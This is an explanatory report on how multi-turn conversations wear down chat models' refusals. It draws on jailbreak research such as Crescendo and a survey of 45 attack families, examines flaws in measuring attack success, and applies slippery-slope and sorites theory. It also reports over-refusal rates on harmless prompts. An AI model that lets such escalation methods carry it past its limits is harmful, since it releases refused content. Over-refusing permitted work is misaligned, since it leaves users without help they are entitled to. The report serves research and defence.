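# How repeated small requests wear down a language model's refusals: mechanisms and defences

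## What does it mean for a model's boundary to erode over a conversation?

A chat model is a language model trained to answer messages in a conversation and to decline some of them. Boundary erosion occurs when such a model refuses a request sent as the first and only message but grants it after a series of smaller requests. The request sent on its own, called a cold request, is the baseline for judging erosion.

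Suppose a cinema chain runs a chatbot that discusses a new murder mystery, with an instruction not to reveal the ending. One visitor opens by asking who did it, and the chatbot refuses to say. Another starts with general remarks about the film, moves on to its themes and characters, then asks how the last act treats each of them. After a dozen friendly exchanges, the chatbot has named the murderer. This counts as erosion because the chatbot withheld the same fact when asked at the start. If it had also told the first visitor, the second conversation would show only that the instruction never worked.

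A model's boundary is the line between what it grants and what it refuses, and it erodes when the model becomes more likely to grant a given request as the conversation goes on. Erosion is a change in likelihood because chat models usually choose their words with some randomness and may refuse a request on one try and grant it on the next. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) argues that the boundary isn't fixed, on the evidence that models which withstand isolated prompts often fail once a dialogue precedes the request. On that view, the boundary lies in a different place for each conversation history rather than wearing away.

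### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the lengthened text until the reply is complete. For a text x and a reply made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole reply is

P(reply | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

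Two things fix these probabilities: the text, and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has set.

A model's weights do not change while people chat with it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) starts from this fact: an AI agent that works out how to handle a difficult request today has to start over when the same request returns tomorrow, unless someone stores the lesson as text outside the model.

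The model also carries nothing over from one turn to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the standard interface to the company's Claude models is stateless, so developers send the full conversation with every request. OpenAI's developer documentation describes its text generation requests the same way. Both companies also offer a version in which the server stores the conversation, so the developer doesn't have to resend it. The earlier messages still go into the model, and OpenAI bills for all of them again as input.

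The context is all the text the model reads before its next reply, including its own earlier replies. Memory features in consumer products add to it. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* explains that, with the chat-history setting on, relevant information from a user's past conversations "may be added to new ones". OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the background process that now writes down such information for ChatGPT and supplies it as context to later chats.

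When each of the two visitors asks the film chatbot for the murderer's name, the model's weights and the question are the same, and only the preceding text differs. Unless the company has swapped the model or put a separate filter in front of it, the different answer must come from that text or from random sampling. A human press officer who gives in at the twelfth question may be tired or embarrassed, but the chatbot does not tire over a conversation. If the second visitor opens a new chat with the memory feature off, the chatbot refuses again.

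Who wrote the earlier text seems to matter little. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) took five conversations that had led a hardened version of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to give answers it refuses when asked without the earlier turns. They pasted each conversation into a single user message, so nothing marked the model's earlier replies as its own. A classifier trained to read the model's internal states gave nearly identical results for the two formats, and the pasted version generally still obtained the answer. The test covered only five conversations and one small model family, but its result fits what the mechanics would predict. It also shows that researchers can cut or rewrite one part of the history, run the same model again, and see whether the answer changes, which students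 of human persuasion cannot do.

### Refusal training and jailbreaks

The model processes the context using weights that refusal training has shaped. After its first training, on vast amounts of text, a model will continue almost any text. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations, adjusting the weights to make the example replies more probable. Some examples pair a harmful prompt with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work finding that refusals need to make up only about 5% of the examples to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. After this stage, the model usually learns from pairs of better and worse replies or from a reward score.

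The training method strongly affects how often a model gives in to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the same base models in three ways and tested them on a standard set of harmful requests and simple disguises, and on harmless prompts that merely look alarming. Google's Gemma-2-9B, when trained to imitate example replies, gave in to 31.0% of the harmful prompts and refused 36.0% of the harmless ones. When the example replies first reasoned about safety, those figures were 7.9% and 0.8%. Training on preference pairs brought the first figure down to 0.0%, but the model still refused 31.6% of the harmless prompts.

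*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a different weakness. Traditional refusal training teaches a model to either comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent, which makes its refusals brittle. OpenAI's o3 answered a technical question in one wording and refused it in a slightly blunter one, though both asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the training on the safety of the model's output instead. The new reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets zero reward however helpful it is.

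The film chatbot's rule comes from an instruction in its context, while refusals of dangerous requests come mostly from the weights. In both cases, training has only made refusal likely in contexts similar to those in training. The model has no separate rule for checking that its answer at turn twelve agrees with its answer at turn one.

A jailbreak is an input designed to obtain what the model has learned to refuse. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes jailbreaking as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. A multi-turn jailbreak is a deliberate attempt to erode the model's boundary over several exchanges. The boundary can also erode when the user has no plan, for example when a film fan just keeps chatting.

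### Measuring success

Researchers report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge (a person or another model) scores as having obtained the refused content. What counts as an attempt varies. Many studies try each request several times and count it as a success if any one try works. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

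1 − (1 − p)^K.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) shows that if each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries is about 60%, even though the chance for each try stays at 1%.

Published comparisons have made this mistake. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The first figure counted the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second counted a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. Sampling 50 responses to each request at a high randomness setting gave a success rate of 83%, higher than the rates reported for most of the elaborate attacks on that model.

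A twelve-turn conversation gives a model twelve chances to slip, while a cold request, made with no earlier turns, gives it only one. This complicates any claim of erosion. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to the same Llama model. When they asked each request once, none produced an answer that their model judge counted as harmful. When they asked each one 100 times, with the same wording and an ordinary randomness setting, half produced at least one harmful answer. A single cold refusal is therefore a weak baseline, and a fair test gives the cold request as many tries as the conversation gets.

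The judge also introduces errors. The crudest judges look for stock refusal phrases and count every other response as a successful attack. In the same benchmarking study, attacks that translate the request into a rare language succeeded 96.0% of the time by that method, but only 2.7% of the time when a model judged whether the response answered the request. Many of the responses counted as successes did not answer it. In 31 of the 50 responses that the researchers reviewed from one model, the model had merely translated the request back into English.

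Model judges also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four of them with 6,642 human labels and finds that, on average, they do only slightly better than chance. Attacks distort a model's output, and a judge tested on one model's style may misclassify another's. The sample includes only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so it leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But flagged responses are the ones counted in a reported success rate.

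A judge can rank two systems wrongly even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each truly fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, and the difference comes entirely from the judge's errors. The judge would produce these rates if it passed 76% of the real successes and 16% of the failures on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Each measured rate is the average of the two percentages for that system, because half of its responses are real successes.

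The attack success rate also depends on other settings, including the target model's size, its system prompt and the model that writes the attacks. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that variants of the same attack can have different success rates. A 70% rate in one paper and a 40% rate in another therefore can't be ranked against each other. Useful comparisons come from within a single study that uses the same judge, target model, requests and number of tries throughout.

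### From single prompts to conversations

Early safety tests consisted of single prompts. Russinovich and colleagues noted that all benchmarks still used single prompts when they presented their Crescendo attack in April 2024. Crescendo begins with general questions and moves towards its target by building on the model's replies. When the researchers tried it by hand on the leading chat systems of the time, it succeeded on nearly every task.

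A few months later, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test with human attackers, described in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes per attempt to obtain 240 kinds of harmful output from models with four recent defences. The testers' success rates exceeded 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated single-prompt attacks, and 91.62% of their successes took more than one turn. Li, Han and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two sets of rates. The human testers could improvise as well as converse, so the gap reflects both human ingenuity and the effect of conversation.

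The number of methods then grew, and Li, Wulianghai and colleagues counted 45 in *SoK*, a survey completed in August 2026. They sorted the methods into four overlapping families. Dialogue-escalation attacks use earlier turns to make a later request look ordinary. Strategy-refinement attacks plan a route to a fixed goal, often revising it after each reply. Trajectory-branching attacks explore several related conversations and use the results of one to guide the others. Session-splitting attacks divide the goal among separate conversations and combine the answers outside them.

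The gap between first and later turns persists in recent models. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 conversations in which users said they meant to treat themselves. Models gave unsafe medical guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. Of the conversations that began safely, 21.5% to 79.9% turned unsafe at the second reply, depending on the type of follow-up question. One model gave unsafe guidance less often than GPT-5.4 Mini at the first turn (25.8% against 33.8%) but had a higher collapse rate afterwards (96.2% against 70.9%). *BLINDSPOT* (2026) likewise finds that an initial refusal does not guarantee later ones in long tasks with software tools, though the effect is small for the strongest models.

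However, more turns do not by themselves mean more compliance. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn refusal rates for eight models working as agents. Four models refused more often in the multi-turn test, and the other four refused less often. The two tests were built independently, so the comparison is rough, but it does not support the idea that refusals weaken simply because a conversation gets longer.

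### One slide, several possible causes

Several things in the conversation could have moved the film chatbot from refusal to disclosure. The talk of themes and characters may have made the last question read like film criticism rather than a request for a spoiler. Or the chatbot had already discussed the fates of four suspects, so refusing to discuss the fifth would have looked arbitrary. Perhaps each question went so little further than the one before that no message looked like the place to stop. The earlier answers may also have cleared everyone but one person, leaving almost nothing for the last question to reveal. Legal scholars distinguish similar mechanisms behind slippery slopes in courts and legislatures. It is also possible that the gradual order didn't matter and the visitor simply asked often enough.

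Any of these processes could produce the same transcript, but the choice of defence depends on which of them operate in language models. Training the model to judge the last question as if it had been asked on its own should help if the conversation had changed how the model interpreted that question. It would not help if the chatbot had already cleared the other suspects one by one, because the visitor could then work out the name without asking.

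## What mechanisms do legal scholars find behind slippery slopes?

People make a slippery slope argument when they oppose a seemingly harmless decision because it may lead to a harmful one. In 1785 James Madison opposed a small tax to support Christian ministers, arguing that an authority able to take three pence for a church could also force citizens to conform to one. People who make such arguments often don't explain how the first decision would lead to the second. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) describes several ways this can happen among voters, legislators and judges.

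Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which someone might find appealing, materially raises the probability that others will make decision B, which that person opposes. Decision B may come gradually or suddenly, and it need not be a larger version of A. Volokh is concerned with whether other people are likely to draw a line between the two, even if there is a good place for one.

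He concedes that slopes would be rare if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time and had tidy preferences. A proposal that was unpopular before A would then be just as unpopular afterwards. Many of his mechanisms depend on real voters, or groups of voters, not meeting these conditions.

### From gun registration to confiscation

Volokh's main example is the claim that registering guns (A) will lead the government to confiscate them (B). He lists six ways this could happen, including these four. Registration could persuade voters that owning a gun is a privilege the state grants and may withdraw. It could pass because it seems too minor to fight, and then add up with other minor measures. A win could give gun-control supporters political momentum. If registering is a nuisance, fewer people may buy guns, which would leave fewer owners to vote against a later ban.

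The other two ways concern the register itself. Police would know from it which houses to search, which would make confiscation easier. It could also give them legal grounds to search, because although the US Constitution forbids searching every home for guns, a judge may accept a registration as sufficient reason to search a particular home.

Volokh finds only these last two fairly plausible in this case, and neither requires anyone to change their mind about guns. He adds that registration could also make confiscation less likely, for example by prompting gun-rights groups to act.

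Gun confiscation followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia, but Volokh says we can't be sure that registration helped cause it. For the same reason, he offers few case studies and relies mostly on hypothetical votes. Researchers can test for this kind of effect in a language model by rerunning a chat without its early turns, which is impossible with historical events.

### Lower costs and preferences with two peaks

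In a cost-lowering slope, a first policy (A) makes a later one (B) cheaper without changing how people judge B. In Volokh's example, a city is considering putting cameras on its street lamps (A) and might later add face recognition and permanent storage (B). Among voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras without the additions, and 60% want the full system. However, 30% of the people in the last two groups think that cameras cost too much.

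An initial proposal for the full system would get 42% of the vote (70% of 60%) and fail. Plain cameras would get 56%, because the 14% who want only those and can accept the price would join the 42%. Once the city has bought the cameras, the objection to their cost disappears, and face recognition wins with 60%. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they like least. If they see this coming, they may vote against the cameras, and the city loses a measure that most people thought useful. Volokh calls this loss the slippery slope inefficiency.

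A first step can make the next one easier as well as cheaper. A small school voucher programme teaches officials how to run a large one, so voters who doubted the government's competence may drop their objection. The gun register lowers a legal barrier as well as a practical one.

Volokh treats cost lowering as a special case of a wider mechanism, which he calls multi-peaked preferences. When three options are ordered by strength (no change, A and B), a voter with single-peaked preferences likes options less the further they are from a favourite, while one with multi-peaked preferences likes both extremes better than A. In the camera example, 18% of voters have multi-peaked preferences. They would rather have no cameras, but if the city is going to pay for them, they want as much surveillance as the money can buy.

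If everyone's preferences have a single peak, the middle option is fairly safe. For example, if 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want plain cameras and 30% want the full system, the moderates can vote with those who want the full system to get plain cameras, and then with those who want no cameras to block the full system. But if enough voters have two-peaked preferences, too few will defend the middle option once it is in place. People can have such preferences for reasons other than cost. Some would prefer marijuana to stay legal but, if there must be a ban, would prefer strict enforcement to a law that everyone ignores.

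### Equality and the cost of a fine line

An equality slope arises when the middle option seems unfair. In Volokh's example, a state that pays only for public schools could offer vouchers for secular private schools or for all private schools, including religious ones. 30% of voters like the secular-only option least because it discriminates against religious schools, though some of them would prefer no vouchers and others vouchers for all private schools. Volokh assumes that any change needs 55% of the vote, since political systems favour the status quo. Vouchers for all private schools would get only 50% at the start, but secular-only vouchers get 60%, and extending them to religious schools then gets 60% too.

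Volokh writes that Dutch court decisions on assisted suicide seem to have followed this pattern. The courts first declined to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients to die. They then extended this leniency to cases where patients had unbearable suffering but were not terminally ill, and later to the case of a patient in lasting mental pain. In 1994 the Dutch supreme court heard the case of a 50-year-old woman whose mental pain came partly from the deaths of her two sons. It found the doctor guilty of neglecting procedural safeguards but imposed no punishment, reasoning that the source of the suffering did not matter if the suffering was unbearable and beyond relief. The courts could have drawn a line at each step, but they found each new case too similar to the last to treat differently.

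A middle position can also fail because it is hard to apply, which Volokh calls an administration cost slope. American courts once gave strong protection to political advocacy in particular. In 1948 the Supreme Court extended that protection to entertainment, largely because it thought the line between informing and entertaining people "too elusive" to enforce. Earlier rulings had not required this result, but the judges preferred a simpler rule to one that would have made them classify magazines as informative or entertaining.

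### Changed attitudes

In an attitude-altering slope, A changes how people judge B. Volokh's main explanation is what he calls the is-ought heuristic, by which people take a law's existence as evidence that the law is right. Someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote may reasonably infer from Congress's ban that it is dangerous. In a survey Volokh cites, 43% of respondents supported racial preferences in federal contracting, but support was 57% when the interviewers mentioned that Congress had enacted such preferences.

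This is better evidence than most of the article offers, because it compares answers to the same question with and without the earlier decision. It doesn't show that people would then go further than Congress had. To go further, they must also draw a general principle from the decision, and Volokh argues that they often draw one that is too broad. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed the police to record, without a warrant, the phone numbers a person dialled. One of its reasons was that customers knew phone companies kept such records for billing. When Congress debated tracking people's internet use in 2001, both sides argued from the phone ruling. By then the reason about billing had dropped out of the debate, although it was the one that did not fit the internet.

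Volokh expects attitudes to shift most when a question seems complex, people have no firm views on it, and they trust the institution that made the first decision. A committed Marxist or a devout Christian fundamentalist has less need to look to the law for guidance.

An earlier decision can also change which options look moderate. Volokh describes an experiment in which half the people offered a cheap camera and a mid-priced one chose the mid-priced one. When the experimenters added an expensive camera, people preferred the mid-priced one to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. This tendency to favour the middle option is called extremeness aversion. A total handgun ban looks extreme next to a ban on small, cheap handguns, but once the smaller ban is law and someone proposes to ban all firearms, the total handgun ban looks like a compromise.

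Attitude and equality slopes can look alike because both lead from one case, A, to a similar one, B. Volokh distinguishes them by how the decision maker regards A. In an equality slope, judges dislike stopping at A and move to B to be consistent. In an attitude slope, they have come to accept A and think the reasons for it also support B.

### Steps too small to resist

In small-change tolerance, people let a measure pass because it seems too minor to oppose, even if they like neither A nor B. Volokh imagines a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which few people own. Most voters would ignore it because their time is limited and little seems to be at stake. Others would defer to politicians or newspapers on a matter so minor, though they would think for themselves about a ban on dozens of common guns. Some opponents would keep quiet to avoid looking petty or extreme. A series of such measures can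 therefore pass even when a single law making the same total change would have failed.

Judges may do something similar. If earlier courts have imposed liability in four closely related situations, a busy judge may accept it with little thought in a fifth that falls among them. The judge would examine a ruling far from the others more carefully.

Splitting a change into small steps can also increase resistance to it. Volokh notes that people who oppose any tax increase may put up more total resistance to ten rises of two percentage points than to a single rise from 20% to 40%. Whether small steps reduce resistance is therefore an empirical question about the people or system facing them.

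### Power and momentum

The remaining two mechanisms change who has influence. One is the political power slope. Suppose half of voters own guns. Owners oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20% and non-owners favour it by 75% to 25%, so the ban loses with 47.5% support. The legislature instead requires new buyers to take a slow and expensive safety course. Over the years, owners fall to 40% of voters. The ban now wins with 53%, although neither group has changed its views.

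Political momentum can build when a defeat makes one side look weaker. After the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, the bill's supporters expected more victories because the National Rifle Association had lost its "aura of invincibility". Volokh attributes the effect to imperfect information. Legislators can only estimate a lobby's strength, and they lower their estimate after a public defeat.

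### Slopes as chains of arguments

In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Mario Rizzo and Douglas Glen Whitman credit Volokh with a wide-ranging study but say that he and others lack a single framework. They argue instead that people in law, ethics and public policy have to justify what they do, so a slope is primarily a series of arguments in which accepting one makes the next more acceptable.

Rizzo and Whitman arrange these arguments in four levels. Decisions apply rules, theories justify rules, and broad shared assumptions, called research programs, limit which theories people take seriously. In one example, a student asks to resit an exam, and the professor replies that the rule requires a doctor's note. The student says that a great-aunt has died and that the rule exists to allow for good reasons. The discussion has moved from what the rule requires to what it should be. A professor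 who would never break the rule may still agree to revise it, with the same result for the student. Rizzo and Whitman conclude that a slope blocked at one level can reappear at the level above.

Their account also explains why equality slopes are hard to predict. Whether two cases are similar depends on a theory of what matters. An orange is like a banana because both are fruit, and a banana is like a cigar because both are long, but nobody concludes that an orange is like a cigar. When people use several such theories, each step in a chain of comparisons can rely on a different one. Vague terms make this easier, and so do clear standards that nobody has the facts to apply.

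The two accounts differ most over costs. For Volokh, the gun register makes confiscation more likely even if it changes nobody's mind. Rizzo and Whitman accept that costs matter but say costs lead to new decisions only through arguments. If the state pays for health care, for example, one person's bad diet becomes an expense for everyone. That expense leads to diet regulation only if voters believe that regulation would save money and that the saving justifies it.

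That account is reasonable for legislation but fits a language model less well. When the film chatbot clears every suspect but one, it reveals the culprit without accepting any new argument about spoilers. Volokh's broader definition covers this case.

### Why not draw the line later?

Sceptics reply that if B is bad, people can accept A now and refuse B when it comes. Rizzo and Whitman call this the automaton objection, because it accuses the slippery slope argument of treating future decision makers as automata who cannot help doing wrong. They give three answers. First, present decisions can change the costs and benefits of future ones. Second, arguments that people have already accepted make others harder to reject. Third, and most important in their view, the later decision belongs to many people rather than a single "we", and no one person controls what they do.

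Volokh relies on the same point. People who support A but oppose B have to worry about other voters, who may prefer to draw the line beyond B. He mentions in a footnote that people may also fear their own future decisions, like smokers who keep no cigarettes in the house while trying to quit. His article doesn't cover that problem, though he thinks some of his framework might apply to it.

The main difficulty in applying Volokh's work to chat models is that his slippery slopes mostly involve different decision makers, while a conversation has one model with one set of weights. The sceptics' reply is therefore stronger here than in politics, because the model that grants A also receives the later request for B and could apply the same standard both times. The first two answers to the sceptics are still available, since earlier replies can make the next request smaller or change the considerations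 that bear on it.

### What carries over to one model

Rizzo and Whitman separate slippery-slope processes that one person could undergo alone, like Robinson Crusoe on his island, from those that need several people. Their only detailed example of the first kind is a decision maker who follows precedent and treats each new case like the last one because the two are close. Over a long series of cases (a sorites), the decision maker can end up treating a case quite unlike the first in the same way. All the other processes they describe need more than one person.

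The reason is partly mathematical. A decision maker who would move from no change to A and then to B, but would refuse to move directly to B, must prefer A to no change, B to A, and no change to B. No consistent ranking of the three options allows this, but a group can have these preferences even if every member's ranking is consistent. In one of Rizzo and Whitman's examples, 51% of voters prefer generous welfare to the status quo, and a different 51% then prefer to add limits on immigration. Yet 98% would rather have kept the status quo than have both policies.

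| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | Generous welfare | Status quo | Welfare with immigration limits |
| 49% | Status quo | Welfare with immigration limits | Generous welfare |
| 2% | Welfare with immigration limits | Generous welfare | Status quo |

A single model with a fixed ranking of the options would not slide in this way. If its refusals weaken, and random variation over repeated tries does not explain why, then something must be changing as the conversation goes on. The model may judge the same request differently, the request may have become smaller, or the model may be comparing it with something new, such as an earlier answer.

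Political power slopes have no counterpart within a conversation, because they need a changing electorate and the model's weights stay fixed. Momentum doesn't carry over either. An early success may encourage a user to keep trying, but it need not change the chance that the model grants a particular request. Administration costs matter in a more limited way. An instruction to discuss a film's plot but never spoil it is hard to apply, so a chatbot will make mistakes on borderline requests. It will also make them when such a request comes with no earlier conversation, so a difficult rule does not by itself explain erosion.

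The cost-lowering mechanism is easy to apply to language models. Volokh's gun register gives the government information that makes its next step easier, and notes from earlier answers do the same for a user. Suppose a model refuses any single request whose answer would reveal more than some amount T. Two answers that each reveal less than T can together reveal more. This can happen without any change in the model's standard, even if the user asks the second question in a new chat.

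Attitude change could carry over in a modified form, in which earlier turns, rather than acts of Congress, may affect how a chat model interprets a request. If Volokh is right that attitudes shift most where views are weak, this erosion should be greatest for borderline requests and smallest for those the model nearly always refuses when asked without the earlier turns.

It is less certain that the equality mechanism applies to language models. Volokh describes voters and judges who dislike treating like cases differently, and his article doesn't show whether a language model has a similar aversion. A model might behave as if it did because a reply that matches the earlier ones is a more probable continuation of the text. If the model's own record matters, an earlier answer should have more effect when the model wrote it than when someone else did. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that pasted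 conversations worked about as well as the originals, which is weak evidence that authorship makes little difference.

Chat models may also show small-change tolerance, though not for the reasons Volokh gives, which are that voters are busy or don't want to seem petty. A model could let small steps pass if it compared each request with the previous one instead of with a fixed standard, as Rizzo and Whitman's follower of precedent does. The last request should then fail if the user sends it without the earlier ones, whereas under cost lowering the last request is harmless enough to succeed by itself.

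In one respect, a chat model is more like a court than a person. At turn twelve, it is like a judge new to a case, reading the earlier rulings. But a court's judges have different views and eventually retire, while the same weights produce every reply in the conversation.

Neither Volokh nor Rizzo and Whitman discuss language models. This report extends their mechanisms to make the predictions in the following table. Each prediction assumes that the conversations being compared include the same number of tries.

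| Mechanism | What the earlier turns change | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude change | How the model judges the request | The model judges the same item differently in context than alone | Its judgement of the item stays the same while it grants the item more often |
| Equality | Which granted case the request resembles | The effect grows with similarity to a granted case, and perhaps depends on who wrote the earlier answer | Unrelated earlier grants work just as well |
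| Cost lowering | How much remains to ask for | The method works across fresh conversations if the user carries the answers over | The method fails unless the earlier turns are in the context |
| Small-change tolerance | The point from which the model measures the next step | Small steps succeed where one jump to the same end fails | A jump after an equally long conversation works just as well |

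## What does the theory of vague boundaries add?

Rules for chat models, such as "don't spoil the film" or "refuse harmful requests", contain words without exact limits. Philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases, in which even someone who knows all the facts can't say whether the word applies. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. If a company settles on emotional harm, its rule is still vague, because it is often unclear whether a remark causes it.

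Vague words allow a chain of small steps to lead from a request anyone would grant to one everyone would refuse. People may care a great deal about where the line is and still be unable to find it. Small steps can also work without vagueness. Volokh's small-change tolerance applies to exact quantities such as tax rates, because voters may not care about a tiny rise.

### The sorites paradox

The Greek philosopher Eubulides usually gets the credit for first stating the sorites paradox, in the 4th century BC. The name comes from the Greek word for heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so by this reasoning a million grains don't make a heap either.

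The film chatbot faces a similar problem. Suppose a critic writes 100 remarks about the murder mystery and orders them by how much they give away. Remark 1 says where the film is set, remark 100 names the murderer, and each remark reveals barely more than the one before. The argument then runs:

1. Remark 1 does not spoil the film.
2. For every n, if remark n does not spoil the film, then remark n + 1 does not spoil it either.
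3. Therefore, remark 100 does not spoil the film.

If F(n) means "remark n does not spoil the film", the premises are F(1) and ∀n (F(n) → F(n + 1)). F(100) follows from them in 99 simple steps. Both premises look true and each step is valid, but the conclusion is plainly false. Premise 2 is the tolerance principle, which holds that a tiny difference never stops a vague word from applying. The argument also works backwards. Remark 100 spoils the film, and removing a tiny detail never makes a spoiler harmless, so remark 1, which tells someone where the film is set, spoils it too.

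It would be easy to reject premise 2 if doing so had no consequences of its own. But the denial of premise 2 is logically equivalent to

∃n (F(n) ∧ ¬F(n + 1)),

which means that some remark is harmless while the next one is a spoiler. Most people find that hard to believe as well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* puts it, competent speakers apparently "both must, and must not, draw a line in the series".

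In a version of the sorites paradox called the forced march, a person goes through a series of cases, each slightly different from the last, and has to give a verdict on every one. If they never change their verdict, they end up saying something absurd, but if they do, they treat two nearly identical cases differently. A chat model in a long conversation is in a similar position, since it has to reply to every message. Unlike the person, it can give a vague or partial answer, but it can't see the later requests and may not recognise that the requests form a series.

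### What the theories imply for a forced march

Epistemicists believe that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On their view, premise 2 is false at one place, perhaps between remarks 47 and 48. Timothy Williamson explains our ignorance by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error, so people can know that a remark is harmless only if very similar remarks are harmless too. Someone who calls remark 47 harmless would therefore be right by luck. Anyone who wants to approve only remarks they know are harmless has to stop before the boundary, which is a reason to start refusing somewhat early.

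Epistemicists admit their view is counterintuitive. Dinis objects in *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox* (2017) that people don't use the word "heap" as if one grain could make a difference. Williamson replies that people's use of a word does fix its boundary, but in a way nobody can trace.

Supervaluationists think that the meaning of a vague word leaves its boundary open. They count a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. Suppose the last harmless remark could acceptably be any from 40 to 60. Remarks 1 to 40 are then definitely harmless, remarks 61 to 100 are definitely spoilers, and remarks 41 to 60 have no settled status. The series does have a cut-off, since it has one however the word is made precise, but no particular remark is definitely the cut-off. A person on the march may switch anywhere in the middle range but must have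 switched by remark 61. The weak point, as Dinis notes, is that the limits of the acceptable range are vague too.

Contextualists hold that the boundary moves as a person judges one case after another. For Hans Kamp, the context consists of the sentences the speaker has already accepted. A chat model is in a similar situation because its earlier replies are part of the text it reads. Once someone has accepted that remark 50 is harmless, the context supports saying the same of remark 51. Each step is true in its own context, but premise 2 as a whole is false, because accepting it would commit the speaker to calling the same remark both harmless and a spoiler.

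Diana Raffman, another contextualist, argued in 1994 that people mistake premise 2 for the weaker claim that someone who considers two neighbouring cases as a pair should treat them alike. The paradox needs verdicts on cases considered one at a time, which the claim about pairs does not supply. At some point, the speaker's way of classifying the cases switches, and the case just before the switch then seems to belong on the new side too. The practical advice for someone on a march is to judge each request by itself instead of asking whether it differs from the last one.

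A fourth approach treats truth as a matter of degree. If the truth of "remark n is harmless" falls evenly from 1 to 0 over the series, it falls by about 0.01 at each step. In one standard version, each step of the argument is then about 0.99 true. People have good reason to find every step convincing, but 99 small losses add up to a false conclusion. On this view, a chatbot might reasonably give less and less detail as the questions get closer to the ending, without suddenly refusing.

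These theories disagree about what a boundary is, but none of them accepts premise 2 as it stands. So the fact that a request goes only slightly further than the last one is never enough to justify granting it. A few philosophers accept the paradox and conclude that vague words are incoherent or apply to nothing, but that conclusion wouldn't much help a chatbot that still has to decide what to reveal.

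### Why an arbitrary line can be worth holding

Raffman later argued that vague words have many permissible stopping places. In a series of ages running down from 90 to 50, one speaker may stop using the word "old" at 70 and another at 65, and the same speaker may stop at a different age the next day. These choices are arbitrary but not mistaken, though it would be a mistake to keep using "old" all the way down to 50. Critics reply that this makes truth too relative, because the same sentence about a 67-year-old is true on one permissible use of "old" and false on another, even if nothing else differs.

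Her view suggests that tests of erosion would give stronger evidence if they used requests that no acceptable reading of the rule would allow. If a model refuses a borderline request made on its own but grants it after a series of small requests, both answers may be permissible, so the change doesn't show that the model's standard has failed.

If a slippery slope argument relies only on the vague boundary between a harmless practice and a harmful one, an obvious reply is to draw a line somewhere between them. Hugh LaFollette's *Living on a Slippery Slope* credits this reply to the legal scholar Frederick Schauer and the philosopher Bernard Williams, author of *Which slopes are slippery?* (2010).

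Many people hesitate to draw such a line because it would be arbitrary. *The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) cites the legal scholar Eric Lode for the view that this reluctance, along with the vagueness of the concepts, underlies many slippery slope arguments. But arguing that two things don't really differ because there is no definite line between them is what LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* calls a "line-drawing fallacy". Remarks 1 and 100 differ greatly, even if nobody can say at which remark the spoilers begin.

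An arbitrary line can also be useful. The cinema chain could tell its chatbot to discuss nothing that happens after the film's eightieth minute. Minute 78 would have served as well, and the rule would block some harmless questions, such as who sings the closing song. But a visitor can't move the line by asking about minute 79 first. The chain also has a good reason not to move it during a conversation. If it made an exception for minute 81 because it is so close to 80, the same reason would support an exception for minute 82.

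Rizzo and Whitman list clear but arbitrary rules among lawyers' methods for resisting slippery slopes, but consider none of the methods foolproof. An arbitrary rule gives no reason for treating people just beyond the line differently, which invites the equality arguments that Volokh describes. LaFollette adds that people may slide even when the argument for sliding is bad. We can't use logic to determine how often that happens.

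### How one classification affects the next

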